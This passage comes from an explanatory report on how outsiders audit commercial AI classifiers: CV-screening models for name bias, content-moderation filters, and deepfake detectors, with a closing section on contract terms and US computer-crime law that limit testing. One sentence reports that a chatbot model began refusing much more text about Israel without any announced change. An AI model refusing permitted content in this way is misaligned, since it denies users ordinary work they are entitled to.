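Some researchers limit what the model writes or do without it. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, assembled 1,073 CVs by combining anonymised career histories with task descriptions copied word for word from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, modelled 1,730 CVs on 1,211 donated by volunteers. The synthetic CVs omit names and photographs, so auditors can add the cues they need for a test.

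Auditors can also change a CV's wording without changing the candidate's skills. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) describes 1,000 pairs of CVs and jobs in which a program replaces words with synonyms, spells out acronyms and rewords job titles. A screener that rejects a CV only after this rewording has failed to recognise equivalent terms.

### Five moderation filters in 2024

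*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of commercial moderation filters. It used both collected and constructed text, with about five million queries sent to five APIs between March and August 2024. Hartmann also led later work on BAFA, which needs far fewer queries.

The researchers started with four public datasets. People wrote the texts in Civil Comments (long online comments), HateXplain (short posts) and SBIC (mainly stereotypes and implied insults). A language model produced much of the fourth, ToxiGen, which contains slur-free hateful statements and harmless statements about the same groups. For each service, the table gives the percentage of harmless texts it flagged (over-blocking) before the slash and the percentage of hateful texts it missed (under-blocking) after it.

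| Service (2024) | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
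| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

One of the figures for OpenAI's filter is probably wrong. Half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so a service's accuracy should be 100% minus the average of its two error rates. The figures for the other four services match this formula, but OpenAI's error rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, while the paper gives 70.3%. If the accuracy is right, OpenAI's filter missed about 54% of the hateful texts instead of 33%, and did no better than Amazon's.

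The services differed most in their cut-offs for flagging text. Google's filter missed few hateful comments in Civil Comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, although it ranked a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 83% of the time. A customer who chose a lower cut-off would have caught more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones.

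The next table shows this ranking measure (AUC, in per cent) for comments about eight groups in Civil Comments. For each group, half of the test comments were about that group and half came from the whole dataset.

| Group (2024 results) | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92 | 72 | 70 | 80 | 91 |
| Black | 86 | 66 | 58 | 73 | 87 |
| Disabled | 96 | 45 | 67 | 83 | 95 |
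| Female | 95 | 61 | 73 | 79 | 94 |
| Jewish | 91 | 58 | 67 | 77 | 93 |
| Latinx | 95 | 73 | 64 | 87 | 98 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 85 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 86 |
| Muslim | 89 | 57 | 63 | 74 | 89 |

Hartmann and colleagues write that the filters did best on texts about women, followed by texts about Black people. The claim about Black people doesn't match the table, in which every service except Google's has its two lowest scores on comments about Black people and LGBTQIA+ people. The worst over-blocking occurred on ToxiGen, where Google's filter flagged up to 99% of the harmless statements about some groups. It flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

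Some of the apparent errors come from the datasets' labels. Two of the researchers read a sample of 1,086 texts that the filters had supposedly missed. Depending on the service, they judged 7% to 12% of these not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. They disagreed with the labels or were unsure more often for ToxiGen, the dataset with machine-written text.

### Swapping the group in a sentence

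Hartmann and colleagues used perturbation sensitivity analysis to test whether a filter reacts to the name of a group or to something else in the comments about it, which cannot be determined from these error rates. The method applies counterfactual fairness to single words. The researchers chose 34 pairs of neutral terms, each naming a marginalised group and a dominant one, such as "gay" and "straight". They put these into existing templates to make 25,738 pairs of sentences, and swapped words in real HateXplain posts to make another 9,190.

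The difference for each pair is the filter's score for the sentence with the dominant group minus its score for the sentence with the marginalised group. For example, if a harmless sentence scores 0.20 with "straight" and 0.44 with "gay", the difference is −0.24. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latinx people tended to score slightly lower than their counterparts, and OpenAI's filter showed the least bias overall. The templates contained no terms for disabled people, and the posts contained very few, so the test could not measure bias against them.

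Google's filter had flagged harmless texts about Muslims very often, yet swapping in a Muslim term hardly raised its score. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", triggered the flags. Another possibility is that the filter reacts to any religion. In a separate analysis of individual words, "christians", "hindu" and "mormon" were among those that contributed most to its false alarms. If "Christian" raises the score as much as "Muslim" does, swapping one for the other shows no bias, even though the filter still blocks harmless discussion of both. As with skin tone and hair length in the face audits, a swap that has no effect does not show that the product works well for the group.

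Another limitation of the swapped posts is that few are harmless. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with a neutral term for a marginalised group are labelled as hate. This may resemble the training data that led filters to associate those terms with hate, but the most important test requires harmless posts.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2024. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and the others may have changed without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeated the same test every two weeks on OpenAI's filter and three chatbot models, using Wikipedia text about 421 topics. In August 2025 one of the models, GPT-4.1, began refusing far more text about Israel, although OpenAI had not announced any change. Such monitoring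 requires the same inputs each time, because otherwise the auditor could not tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

### From correspondence audits to CV software

Researchers tested employers for discrimination long before they tested software. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers applications from invented, equally qualified people, varying only a cue such as the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent employers CVs with distinctively white or Black names. According to Nghiem and colleagues, the callback rates differed by 50%.

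The design carries over easily to software, and in some ways it works better there. An auditor can submit the same CV under two names to a program that scores each CV separately, then compare the scores, whereas an employer who received both would become suspicious. Scores can also reveal differences too small to change a yes-or-no answer. However, a difference in scores affects a candidate only if it moves them across a cut-off or changes what a recruiter does.

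### One CV under two names

Suppose an auditor sends the same CV under two names to a language model that scores candidates from 0 to 100, and it gives Emily 71 and Lakisha 68. The three-point difference could be a penalty for the name, or the model's scores might vary even when the CV and name stay the same.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured this variation by scoring 572 real CVs seven times each without changing them. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.1, or about 5.8 points, so a three-point gap is not unusual even when the CV is unchanged.

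Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. With n pairs, the margin of error is about 1.96 × 5.8 / √n, or roughly half a point for 572 pairs. A margin of a quarter of a point would require about 2,100 pairs. A steadier model requires far fewer. JEV, which TypeSafe AI sells for making quick decisions, had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so about 30 pairs would give the same margin. These estimates hold only if the name has the same effect on every CV. If it helps some candidates and hurts others, the auditor needs more pairs.

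Adding more CVs to a hiring audit does not make up for using too few names. A thousand pairs of CVs that all use Emily and Lakisha give a precise estimate for those two names, but the result may not hold for other names that signal the same groups. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names for most groups, while Nghiem and colleagues used 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

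### What the hiring audits found

Ul Haq and colleagues added one line to the top of each CV, with either a name or a statement such as "Ethnicity: Asian". They compared JEV and an open model, Laya, with two OpenAI models. The table shows how much the scores varied between runs, how often a CV from a model's usual top five fell out of it on a rerun, and how much the names changed the scores. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

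| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Dropped from top five on a rerun | Black names compared with white | Women's names compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9% | +0.24* | +0.16* |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6% | −0.02 | +0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3% | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Laya | 0.00 | 0.0% | −0.07* | −0.08* |

JEV's preferences are statistically significant mainly because its results vary so little between runs. The effects on women's names were at least as large in the OpenAI models, but noise obscured them. For a candidate near the cut-off, the noise matters more than any of these biases. Almost a third of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five could lose their place if the employer simply reran the program.

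The direction of JEV's bias also differs from earlier findings. In a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, the models favoured CVs with white-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. Ul Haq and colleagues cite other recent work in which newer models sometimes favour groups that older ones disadvantaged. An auditor should therefore look for bias in either direction.

None of the four models was good at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. On a separate set of labelled CVs, the three commercial models ranked a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only 63% to 65% of the time, and Laya barely did better than chance. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found that this kind of weakness can distort a bias audit. He sent matched fictitious CVs to eight widely used AI platforms and also tested whether they could tell relevant experience from irrelevant.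 Several platforms that seemed relatively unbiased could not. A system that gives everyone about the same score treats all groups alike, so it could pass the kind of bias audit New York City requires for hiring software. Auditors should include some clearly unsuitable candidates and check that the system rejects them.

Nghiem and colleagues studied whether bias could enter hiring indirectly, through generated CV summaries. Four language models summarised each CV under eight different names, producing 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a final one on how well the candidate suited the job. Two models then scored the candidates' fit from 1 to 10. When the models were given the CVs, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the final sentences, no group had a consistent advantage, but the average gap between a candidate's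 highest and lowest scores across the eight names rose from 0.53 to 0.74 points.

An audit that compared only group averages would miss this. If three of a candidate's eight versions clear a cut-off and five do not, 3 × 5 = 15 of the 28 possible pairs of names lead to different decisions. But the names may not cause most of the spread, since any random variation also produces some spread. When a new name greatly changed the tone of the final sentence, a rerun under the same name also changed it greatly in 72% to 88% of cases.

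Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write 100 basic candidates for five jobs and then add cues about gender, age, residence, language or disability. They found no large shifts in scores, but some measures of ranking gave borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral CVs, which had no added cues, so it cannot be evidence of bias.

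The studies tested quite different things, and only one of them examined a finished hiring product.

| Study | What it tested | Product or stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | their own CV sorter, for accuracy and not for bias | hiring product in use |
| Webster | eight public AI platforms | products, but not built for hiring |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | three commercial models and one open model | mostly products, with the researchers' own scoring rules |
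| Nghiem and colleagues | four language models in a simulated hiring process | stand-in |
| Yashwant and colleagues | a ranking program typical of hiring software | stand-in |
| Jouanneau and colleagues | models that match profiles to projects | stand-in |

A finished hiring product might remove names before scoring, as the sorter built by Mohammadi and colleagues does, which would prevent the name effects measured on a language model. The product might also add its own biases.

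### What a name signals

Ul Haq and colleagues point out that names can suggest nationality, social class or age as well as race and gender. If a screener marks down a Black name that is most common in poor families, the cause could be race, class or both. An auditor can partly separate the two by including names associated with different social classes within each racial group. If the screener marks down white names associated with poverty just as much, class is the more likely explanation.

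But if the auditor uses only middle-class Black names, the test may miss a penalty that many Black applicants would face. As with hairstyles in edited faces, it is better to report results for several kinds of names.

Stating the attribute outright avoids the ambiguity, but few real applicants do so. The two methods can produce different results. JEV scored CVs with African names 0.11 points higher than those with North American names, but the gap was 0.37 points when the CV stated the region of origin. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that names account for most of JEV's remaining bias. Some of their ranking results support this, but the largest effect on scores came from an explicit statement.

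### When a model grades its own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a further problem for audits that rely on generated CVs. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common, and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of the model's own text across the major models. The bias is the difference between the two summaries' chances of being chosen, so a bias of 82% means the model picked its own summary about 91% of the time.

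In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Models were less consistent in preferring their own writing to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own.

When a screening model favours CVs written in its own style, how much this harms an audit depends on the audit's design. If the auditor generates one CV and inserts two different names, the style raises both scores equally, so the difference between them remains meaningful. The preference could still hide a bias by pushing both scores close to the maximum. If the auditor generates a separate CV for each name, the text may describe the two people differently, and the scores then reflect the writing as well as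 the name. Comparing generated CVs with human-written ones is riskier still, because the screener will appear to favour whichever group has more generated CVs.

The problem also affects the answers an auditor uses to judge a screener. In the dataset by Jouanneau and colleagues, Google's Gemini models wrote the profiles and also scored how well each suited each project. Three people checked 80 of these scores and agreed with Gemini about as often as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the scores are reasonable for these profiles. But Gemini wrote all of them, so the check cannot show whether Gemini would give a lower score to an equally good profile written by a person.

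Yashwant and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write and to score the CVs. This helps, but models from different companies may still share preferences that human authors do not. Repeating part of the audit with human-written CVs, with the names inserted mechanically, is more reliable. Ul Haq and colleagues worked this way, although the names came from GPT-6 Luna, one of the models they tested.

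## Testing detectors of AI-made media with newly generated media

Banks, newsrooms and social media platforms buy classifiers that label a photograph, video or voice recording as authentic or as a deepfake, meaning that AI made or altered it. When an auditor tests other classifiers, generated inputs stand in for real ones, and the realism gap can distort the result. A deepfake detector, however, is meant to recognise generated media, so one that identifies a generated face by its flaws is working correctly.

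Because the auditor made the fakes, no one else needs to label them. The hard decisions are which generators to include, how to compress or edit the files afterwards, and how soon to replace them. The auditor still has to get authentic media elsewhere, and it can cause as many problems as the fakes.

### Made fakes and collected fakes

Podonos runs a speech benchmark built this way. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, the vendor that came first, describe it in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. The benchmark has 4,524 short English clips. Half are authentic recordings from three public speech collections, and about 25 voice generators made the other half. Podonos keeps the labels and the full list of generators secret.

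A test that uses newly generated media covers only the generators its makers chose. Testers can instead collect fakes that are already circulating, but then they have to work out which files are fake. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, many of them through the free detection site TrueMedia.org. A team of seven traced items to their sources, read fact-checks, looked for signs of manipulation, and dropped any items they could not classify.

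They then tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, in the versions available in December 2024. The best model for each medium correctly classified 82% of images, 78% of videos and 89% of audio. Contracts with the providers prevented the researchers from saying whose models these were.

Chandra and colleagues argue that a detector should be at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they double-checked. But the labellers could use search engines and original footage, while a detector may have only the file. The audio result is also somewhat circular, because when the team could not determine from sources whether a voice was synthetic, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

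These figures are now out of date. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained ordinary open vision models on 60% of the benchmark's images. The best model classified 81% of the remaining images correctly, one point below the best commercial product. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026), both employees of the vendor BitMind, report that their own detector scored 85.8% on images without being trained on the benchmark. On video it scored 73.0%, still below the best commercial model of 2024.

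### When most of the test files are fake

People report files that look suspicious, so collected test sets often contain far more fakes than authentic files. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes. Ten hired annotators labelled the files, and experts on political deepfakes rechecked the doubtful ones. The researchers ran the tools in September 2025.

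They state that 214 of the images were fake, but their results are consistent only with 200 fake images and 32 real ones. With that mix, a rule that calls every image fake would be right 86% of the time. The table compares this rule with six of the nine image tools. The last column is calculated from each tool's published accuracy and the share of fakes it missed.

| Image tool (September 2025) | Accuracy (%) | Fakes missed (%) | Real images flagged |
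|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything fake | 86.2 | 0 | 32 of 32 |
| Reality Defender | 93.5 | 5.5 | 4 of 32 |
| Is It AI | 89.6 | 12.0 | 0 of 31 |
| AI or Not | 89.2 | 12.0 | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | 83.6 | 18.5 | 1 of 32 |
| Winston | 61.6 | 43.5 | 2 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector | 49.6 | 58.5 | 0 of 32 |

Hive's tool is less accurate than the rule but far more useful, because the rule flags every authentic image. However, there are too few false alarms to rank the tools by them. One false alarm in 32 authentic images is a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 16%.

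All three video tools did worse than labeling every video fake, which would have been right for 81.5% of the videos. By Lin and colleagues' own figures, Hive's tool missed 66% of the fakes and flagged only about three of the 32 real videos, so it tended to mistake fake videos for real ones, though they describe the opposite tendency. AI or Not missed 17% of the fakes and flagged about 19 of the real videos.

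The newer *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) has the same imbalance, with 79 fake images and 21 real ones. It tested five commercial products, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open-source detectors. The researchers deliberately chose difficult images, including face swaps, stills from generated videos and real photographs with one small AI edit. Of the 100 images, 78 are no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The AUC column shows how well each product ranked fakes above real images.

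| Vendor (July 2026) | Accuracy (%) | Fakes missed (%) | Real images flagged | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96 | 1 | 3 of 21 | 98 |
| Reality Defender | 85 | 16 | 2 of 21 | 89 |
| TruthScan | 49 | 65 | 0 of 21 | 92 |
| Hive | 45 | 70 | 0 of 21 | 90 |
| Sightengine | 41 | 75 | 0 of 21 | 70 |

Calling every image fake would have scored 79%, higher than three of the five products did. TruthScan and Hive gave fakes higher scores than real images about nine times in ten. But they missed most of the fakes, because those scores were still below 0.5, the cut-off for calling an image fake. Deshmukh and colleagues blame the products' default settings, but they applied that cut-off themselves. TruthScan also returns its own verdict, which the researchers did not use, so its customers may see different results.

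Deshmukh and colleagues also conclude that Neural Defend and Reality Defender are the only two systems that a customer could plausibly trust without human review. Twenty-one real images are too few to support that conclusion. Neural Defend raised false alarms on three of them, or 14%, with an interval from 5% to 35%. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once and give no intervals, and they rightly call the benchmark a stress test rather than an estimate of accuracy in use.

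### Which generators, and what happened to the file

A detector's score can depend heavily on a few generators. BitMind's detector separated fakes from real images almost perfectly for 18 of 21 image generators, with an AUC of at least 99.9%, but its AUC for another, Hourglass, was only 85.6%. At the standard cut-off, the detector caught every image from DALL-E 3 and FLUX, which generate whole pictures, but only between 41% and 53% of the images from four programs that repaint part of a photograph. An auditor who tested only whole pictures would miss this weakness.

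Files also change before they reach a detector, because platforms compress them and fraudsters edit them. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev tested how these changes affect detection. They made more than 500,000 face-swap images with two widely used programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six open-source detectors on them. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, which sells identity verification and so has an interest in showing that free detectors fall short. They did publish their images and code, but they tested no commercial products, including Sumsub's.

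Three of the six detectors had an AUC above 60% on SimSwap images, and only two did on Inswapper images. The table shows how edits to the SimSwap images changed the AUC (in per cent) of the three better detectors.

| Detector | Unedited | JPEG compression | Shrunk to 128 pixels | Sharpened by an AI enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 95.5 | 85.5 | 38.6 | 77.7 |
| MAT | 79.7 | 88.1 | 83.0 | 76.3 |
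| CADDM | 78.2 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 59.8 |

MAT did better when the fakes were compressed, even though compression destroys detail. This is probably because Pirogov and Artemev edited only the fakes and left the real photographs unchanged, so a detector that reacts to compression itself appears better at finding fakes. They noticed the effect, but it undermines the whole comparison because customers' authentic photographs are compressed too. The same problem affects the 99.6% that BitMind reports for its detector on enhanced fakes, compared with 93.6% on unedited ones, since the detector may be recognising the enhancer. An auditor should apply every edit to both the real and the fake images.

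A detector's score also depends on which authentic photographs are used in the test. On SimSwap images, the detector MAT had an AUC of 98.8% with one collection of real faces and 49.0%, no better than guessing, with another.

### Detectors and tests both age

To measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated, Miyachi and Uys ran three versions of BitMind's image detector on pictures from recent generators, none of which the oldest version had seen in training. The AUC was 84.2% for the November 2025 version, 89.1% for January 2026, and 90.2% for April 2026. For video, the AUC rose from 86.4% to 93.6% across three versions from the same period.

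The later versions had trained on output from the same generators, so the comparison measures how much worse a detector does after five months without updates, not how well the newer versions handle generators they have never seen. BitMind also uses constant updates as a selling point for its detector. Still, the audit of political deepfakes also suggests that detectors do worse without updates. Three detectors from a US government research programme that has ended got between 9% and 23% of the images right.

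A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time, because vendors learn what works on it. On the Podonos benchmark, the leader's error rate fell from 1.95% in May 2026 to 0.07% in October. Some of this drop must be real progress, but vendors can submit a new model every month and learn a little more about the same clips from each score.

NIST, the US standards institute, tries to keep its test material up to date by having participants produce it. In its GenAI programme, some participants generate content, others build detectors to recognise it, and a third group, the prompters, writes instructions for language models. New generators can therefore enter the test as soon as a team uses them. However, a detector's score depends on who else took part, so a better score in a later round does not necessarily mean a better detector.

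NIST's programme offers buyers little so far. The latest results NIST lists are in a June 2025 report on its 2024 pilot, which covered only text. Rounds on text and on image watermarks opened in October 2026, and rounds on images and audio are due to follow.

### Files that a tool declines to judge

Some detectors reject files that are too short, contain no visible face or have the wrong format. Most of these tests leave such files out of the accuracy figure, which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of 80 easy files and 50% of 20 hard ones. Its accuracy across all 100 is 86%. If it rejects the hard files, its reported accuracy rises to 95%.

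Benchmarks of detectors that can decline files should report coverage, the share of files that received a verdict. On the Podonos benchmark, Reality Defender declined 17.2% of the clips, Corsound AI 14.3% and Hiya 2.3%. Reality Defender declined every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. Hiya ranked fifth, with 99.1% accuracy on the clips it accepted. Counting its refusals as errors would lower its accuracy to 96.9% and put it eleventh. The same change would lower Reality Defender's accuracy from 71% to 59%.

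Whether a refusal should count as an error depends on what the customer does with the declined file. If a person checks it, the refusal takes extra time but causes no mistake, but if it goes through unchecked, declining a fake is as bad as missing it. Podonos also tested whether the declined clips were harder by rescoring the systems that had accepted everything on only the clips that the others had accepted. The rescored systems' accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +4.2 percentage points, so refusals sometimes did remove difficult clips.

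An accuracy figure can be almost meaningless without coverage, the share of inputs the tool accepted. Lin and colleagues report 91% accuracy on images for Incode, a tool designed for identity checks that rejects pictures without a large enough face, but they do not report how many images it accepted. Their figures are consistent with 56, 168 or 224 images, in which case it would have wrongly flagged 24%, 92% or 52% of real images, respectively. The 24% rate is unlikely because Incode's AUC was 53%, close to guessing.

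### How many flagged files are fake?

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 uploads, and 1% of them are fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic files. It will flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 authentic files. Only 90 of the 585 flagged files, about 15%, are fake. In general,

share of flagged files that are fake = d·p / (d·p + a·(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, a is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of fakes among all files.

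Catching every fake would raise the share of flagged files that are fake to only 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%. If half the files people sent to a fact-checker were fake, about 95% of those the same detector flagged would be fake.

A detector's precision, the share of the images it flags that are fake, depends on how common fakes are, so it does not carry over from a test to a platform. The best commercial image model in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had a precision of 99%, but about 61% of the test images were fake. It caught 71% of the fakes, and these figures imply that it flagged about 1% of the real images. At the same rates, on a platform where 1% of images are fake, roughly 40% of the images it flagged would be fake.

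BitMind's detector had a slightly higher AUC on the same benchmark (91.5% against 90%), but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. If 1% of videos were fake, about four in five flagged videos would be authentic. Miyachi and Uys deserve credit for publishing these figures, which many vendors leave out. Neural Defend's false-alarm rate on VendorBench-100 was 14%. If that rate held for ordinary photographs, and 1% of them were fake, only about one flagged image in 15 would be fake.

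### Advertised and measured accuracy

Lin and colleagues found several vendors advertising accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the nine image tools they tested scored below 65%. They do not say which claims belong to which tools. Selvarajan and colleagues note that most vendors rely on internal test sets that nobody else can inspect, or on public data the vendors chose.

Neural Defend reports 99.93% accuracy, or three errors in 4,524 clips. Podonos did the scoring, which makes this better evidence than an internal test. But Neural Defend ran the clips through its own models and submitted the answers, and under the current rules a vendor sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. The authentic clips also come from public collections, so a detector trained on them might recognise those recordings but be worse at recognising authentic speech in general. There is no evidence that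 this happened, but the benchmark cannot rule it out.

The best audio model in Deepfake-Eval-2024 scored only 89%. The test material probably explains much of the difference from the Podonos results, since Podonos uses clean English speech, while Deepfake-Eval-2024 uses internet recordings in 42 languages, some with noise or music. Chandra and colleagues found that background music alone lowered the accuracy of retrained open detectors by about 18%. Detectors have also improved since 2024. Nobody has published results for one version of a commercial product on both sets, so the effects of easier test material and better detectors are hard to separate.

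Results for the same vendor vary just as much. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of fakes missed, then the percentage of authentic files flagged.

| Test | Hive | Reality Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Political images, September 2025 | 18.5 / 3 | 5.5 / 13 |
| VendorBench-100 images, July 2026 | 70 / 0 | 16 / 10 |
| Podonos speech clips, October 2026 release | 31 / 2 | 4 / 54 |

The last row isn't comparable with the first two because it covers speech rather than images. Hive missed almost four times as large a share of the fakes in VendorBench-100 as in the other image test, probably mainly because VendorBench-100 has smaller and deliberately harder images. Lin and colleagues also used Hive's own verdict of real or fake, while Deshmukh and colleagues applied their own cut-off to its score. Hive may have changed its model between the tests, too.

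A buyer can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate without generating any media. A bank, for example, can take a few hundred recorded calls that it knows are authentic and run them through the detector before signing a contract. If the detector flags none of 300 calls, its false-alarm rate on such calls is probably below 1%. If it flags 15, most of its alerts will be false unless fakes are common.

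## What stops outsiders from testing commercial interfaces

A vendor has good reason to let a bank try its deepfake detector before buying it, but much less reason to help a researcher who plans to publish the results. The researcher may face contract terms that restrict testing, unsettled computer-crime law and limits on the number of queries, and some vendors will not sell to researchers at all.

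### Contract terms

Restrictions on benchmarking are older than commercial AI. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist David DeWitt helped compare several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and other database makers followed. Such a rule is still called a DeWitt clause.

Some cloud providers adopted similar rules. Microsoft (2021) barred customers from using its APIs for "performance testing" of its products without a signed agreement, though that wording may have changed since. An undated post on Google's developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, reproduces a Google Cloud rule that lets customers run benchmarks but requires "Google's prior written consent" to publish them. The post is about a database, so an auditor of Google's classifiers would need to check the current terms.

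Under its terms of May 2026, AWS lets customers benchmark its services without its consent, on two conditions. They must disclose "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark" to AWS and in anything they publish. They must also let AWS benchmark their own products, even if their own terms forbid it. A blog post republished by Hacklines suggests that the second condition lets Amazon retaliate against competitors that use DeWitt clauses. This condition rarely affects universities, because they usually have no competing product.

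The first condition is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to keep a test set secret and reuse it, because the auditor may have to give the set to AWS, which could then train on it. Generated inputs partly solve this, since the auditor can hand over the old images and make new ones for the next test. But AWS could use the same method to make training images.

The rules for unreleased products are stricter. AWS customers may use what they learn from testing a beta service only for internal evaluation, and must keep it confidential. Microsoft likewise limits its early access previews to internal testing and feedback. Independent researchers therefore usually cannot publish an audit of a new classifier until it is generally available.

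AI companies' terms are aimed more at copying and scraping. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them to bypass its rate limits or, with some exceptions, to use its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit scraping and allow automated access only through an API key or with explicit permission. An auditor who wants to test the consumer app at scale must therefore either get permission or test the API and assume that the two behave alike.

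Rules against copying could affect an ordinary audit. BAFA, the query-saving method described earlier, trains small models to imitate a filter's scores. Microsoft's 2026 terms for its ready-made AI services forbid customers to use the output to train "a similar or competing product or service". Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". It would be hard to call a small imitation a competing product if it never leaves the auditor's computer. Publishing it so that others can check the audit would be riskier.

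Companies enforce their terms, and closing a researcher's account can stop a study without a lawsuit. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, citing its rules against scraping.

### Is it a crime to break the terms?

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of service was exceeding authorised access.

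In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers challenged the reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that makes it a crime to break a website's terms. They wanted to post invented job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, much as earlier researchers had sent employers invented CVs. The sites' terms prohibited false accounts. In March 2020 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the Act. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

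The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, even though he had broken department policy. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who may enter part of a system doesn't commit this crime by entering it for a bad reason.

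In a footnote to Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or whether contracts and policies can too. An auditor who uses a valid API key within its limits is in a fairly strong position, even if the terms forbid benchmarking. If the provider revokes the key and the auditor signs up again under another name, a prosecutor could argue that the new access was unauthorized.

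In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This helps people looking for security holes, but the policy's definition of such research doesn't clearly cover tests for racial bias. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

Breach of contract is a separate risk. The analytics company hiQ persuaded a federal appeals court in April 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act. But later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. US states and other countries also have computer-misuse laws.

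### What queries cost

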